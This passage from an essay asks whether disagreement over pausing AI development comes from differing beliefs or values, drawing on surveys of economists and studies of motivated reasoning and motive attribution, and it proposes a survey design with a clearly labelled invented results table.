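This looks like a small case of mistaking a belief for a value. Someone who thinks catastrophe is 20% likely doesn't need to be unusually cautious to worry about it. But the sceptics may have named the argument they found most persuasive, without meaning that it had moved the other side. The evidence is also only a few survey answers from 11 people.

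### When economists disagree about policy

Friedman argued in 1953 that policy disputes come mostly from different predictions. Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998), in *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*, tested this claim by surveying specialists at 40 leading American research universities in 1996. Sixty-five labour economists replied (a 39% response rate), as did 69 public economists (66%), who study taxes and government spending. Each respondent rated several policies and estimated quantities relevant to those policies, such as how many teenage jobs a higher minimum wage would destroy. Respondents also answered four questions about values, covering redistribution, the balance between efficiency and equality, and individual versus social responsibility.

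The typical correlation between a values answer and a policy opinion was 0.53 among labour economists and 0.35 among public economists. The typical correlation between an estimate and a policy opinion was only 0.18 and 0.13, respectively. Using only the estimates that should matter for the particular policy raised these last two figures by only 0.01 and 0.02.

The averages hide large differences between policies. The table shows how much of the variation in support Fuchs and colleagues could account for statistically.

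| Policy | Relevant estimates alone | Values alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | 2.5% | 51% | 51% |
| Raise welfare payments to poor families (labour economists) | 4% | 47% | 51% |
| End affirmative action | 20% | 28% | 36% |
| Pay for schools from state instead of local taxes | 24% | 11% | 27% |

Values explain most of the disagreement over policies that mainly move money from one group to another. This is partly because saying you favour redistribution is close to saying you favour higher welfare payments. For school funding, people's estimates of the effect on test scores explain more of the disagreement than their values do.

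The survey may also understate how much beliefs matter. Economists could have read the same question in different ways, which would make their answers noisier and weaken the correlations. The researchers also chose which estimates to ask about, and a respondent's opinion may have depended on one they left out. For instance, a labour economist might support a higher minimum wage because of its effect on family incomes, regardless of its effect on teenage employment. Even so, the results are strong evidence against assuming that experts who disagree about policy must disagree about facts.

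A pause resembles school funding because people argue about whether it would work, and redistribution because it can shift benefits from people alive now to future people. Beliefs about AI vary far more than most of the economists' estimates: the forecasting panel's two medians differ by a factor of more than 150. But the break-even reductions in the 2025 LessWrong thread also varied widely, from 0.002 to 1 percentage point, a factor of 500. So neither the economists' survey nor the studies of AI risk can show whether beliefs or values usually determine the verdict on a pause.

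### Beliefs that follow values

A value can also influence a verdict by changing the factual estimate behind it. The economists' values were weakly correlated with their estimates. Among labour economists, 30% of the correlations were statistically significant, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance. Fuchs and colleagues couldn't tell whether the values or the estimates came first. People who like redistribution may persuade themselves that it costs little, or people who think it costs a lot may come to value it less.

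Experiments can separate differences in values from differences in beliefs. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay (2014) varied the proposed remedy for climate change and found that Republicans were more willing to accept a scientific forecast of warming when the remedy relied on the free market rather than regulation, an effect they called solution aversion. The remedy has no bearing on whether the forecast is right, so the difference suggests that dislike of regulation affected what people believed.

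Research on cultural cognition, the tendency for people's beliefs about risk to fit their social group's outlook, suggests the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. Dan Kahan and colleagues (2012) found that Americans with different cultural outlooks disagreed most about the risk of climate change when they were good with numbers and knew a lot of science. This could be because able people are better at defending what they want to believe, but people who trust different sources can also draw different conclusions from the same evidence without wanting either to be true.

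Solution aversion could easily affect the argument about AI. Someone who hates the idea of an international regulator may give a low probability of catastrophe, or doubt that delay would help. Someone who already distrusts technology companies may do the opposite. Each person's estimate of how much risk a year of delay removes would then partly reflect their values, and new evidence might change it less than one would expect.

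Researchers could test whether people's feelings about a remedy affect their forecasts of the danger. They would describe the same danger to two randomly chosen groups, telling one that the likely response is more money for safety research and the other that it is a global agency with power to shut down data centres. Everyone would then estimate the chance of catastrophe if nobody does anything. The question excludes any response because people can reasonably think that one would work better than the other. A difference between the groups would show that liking or disliking the remedy had affected the forecast.

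### How people explain their opponents

Glenn Reeder and colleagues (2005) found that people attribute worse motives to those who disagree with them, on issues including abortion and the war in Iraq. *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict* (Waytz, Young and Ginges, 2014) reports five studies of groups in longer conflicts, with participants including 661 American Democrats and Republicans, 995 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians.

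People tended to say that their own side acted more from love of its members than from hatred of the other side, and that their opponents did the reverse. Both sides can't be right. Among the Americans, Waytz and colleagues found this pattern regardless of party. People with a stronger bias were less willing to negotiate or vote for a compromise. Offering money for accurate answers reduced the bias, so some people can probably explain their opponents' motives more accurately than they usually do.

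The evidence is thinner than the size of these samples suggests. Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, wrote that nobody had yet replicated the effect. They put nearly the same questions to 635 American partisans, about three quarters of them Democrats. People who felt more threatened by the other party rated its motives more negatively, but ratings of their own party's motives did not vary with how threatened they felt. Because the researchers only measured the feeling of threat, it may be a result of the hostile view rather than its cause.

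If threat does make people judge motives more harshly, people arguing about a pause are unlikely to judge each other's motives fairly. A supporter may think that opponents will get everyone killed, while an opponent may think that a sick parent will die because of a pause.

Harsh explanations are sometimes correct, though. In *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, Weisel and Böhm had football fans and supporters of political parties choose between helping their own group and hurting a rival one. Hatred influenced some choices, depending on how bitter the rivalry was, whether it had a moral basis, and whether the choice meant harming the rivals or just withholding a benefit from them.

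These experiments apply only partly to the AI dispute. They show that people often judge their opponents' motives unfairly, but whether someone acts from love or hatred is a different question from whether a disagreement comes from beliefs or values. Someone can wrongly think an opponent of pausing is callous without thinking that person is motivated by hatred. The two AI camps also overlap socially much more than Israelis and Palestinians do, and the forecasters who spent weeks together described each other's arguments fairly well.

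### A direct test

None of these studies asked people on each side of the pause debate to estimate the other side's beliefs and values separately. A study that did would need people with firm views on a pause, such as AI researchers, government advisers and campaigners. It would also need many more of them than the forecasting panel had, because detecting a correlation of 0.2, about the size of the one between the economists' estimates and their opinions, takes roughly 200 people.

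Everyone would judge the same proposal, such as the 12-month halt in the United States and China suggested earlier, and estimate the chance of catastrophe from launching immediately and from launching after the halt.

The questions about values should avoid AI as far as possible, so that beliefs about it don't affect the answers:

- **Discounting:** would you choose a programme that saves 100 lives now, or one that saves 120 in ten years? Someone who finds them equally good discounts at about 1.8% a year.
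- **Risk attitude:** a certain loss of 1% of humanity and a 1% chance of losing everyone have the same average death toll. How small would the chance of losing everyone have to be before you preferred it to the certain loss?
- **Whose interests count:** how much should people sacrifice now to prevent an extinction two centuries away, when everyone alive today will be dead?

Participants would also state their break-even reduction directly. If it is far from what their other answers imply, they probably care about something the questions missed, such as consent or freedom.

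Each person would then guess how a typical person with the opposite verdict had answered. Researchers can pay people for accurate guesses because they have the real answers to compare them with. The table shows invented results, in percentage points of risk, that would demonstrate the misreading.

| Whose answers | Risk removed by the year | Break-even reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters of the pause | 4 | 0.5 |
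| Opponents of the pause | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Supporters' guess about opponents | 3 | 5 |
| Opponents' guess about supporters | 0.4 | 0.1 |

In this example, the disagreement comes from beliefs, because opponents would support the pause if they adopted the supporters' forecast but not if they adopted only the supporters' break-even reduction. Yet supporters guess that opponents expect a large benefit and demand an enormous one, while opponents guess that supporters will accept almost any benefit. Both guesses correctly predict the other side's verdict, so a survey that recorded only verdicts would miss that both sides mistake a difference in beliefs for one in values. In the opposite error, the two sides differ mainly in their break-even reductions, but their guesses exaggerate the difference in forecasts.

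The order of the questions may affect the answers, because people may choose estimates that fit a verdict they have just given. Fuchs and colleagues reversed the order for a random half of the labour economists they surveyed. The order significantly changed the answers on only one policy. Support for higher welfare payments was lower when the estimates came first, but fewer people replied to that version. A study of pausing AI could vary the order in the same way and check whether the estimates change.

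A survey could also test how firmly people hold their estimates of how much risk a pause would remove. Bowes (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity*, measured rigidity by how little people changed their beliefs in response to evidence, in two American studies with 6,181 participants. Researchers could show a random half of each side new results on how quickly safety research is advancing. If an opponent's estimate rises above the reduction in risk at which they had said a pause would break even, and they still oppose it, their estimate didn't decide their verdict.

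The other half could see the opposing side's real answers instead. Researchers would then ask all participants what they think of their opponents' motives and which compromises they would accept, such as a shorter pause or one that starts later. That would show whether correcting the misreading makes agreement easier.
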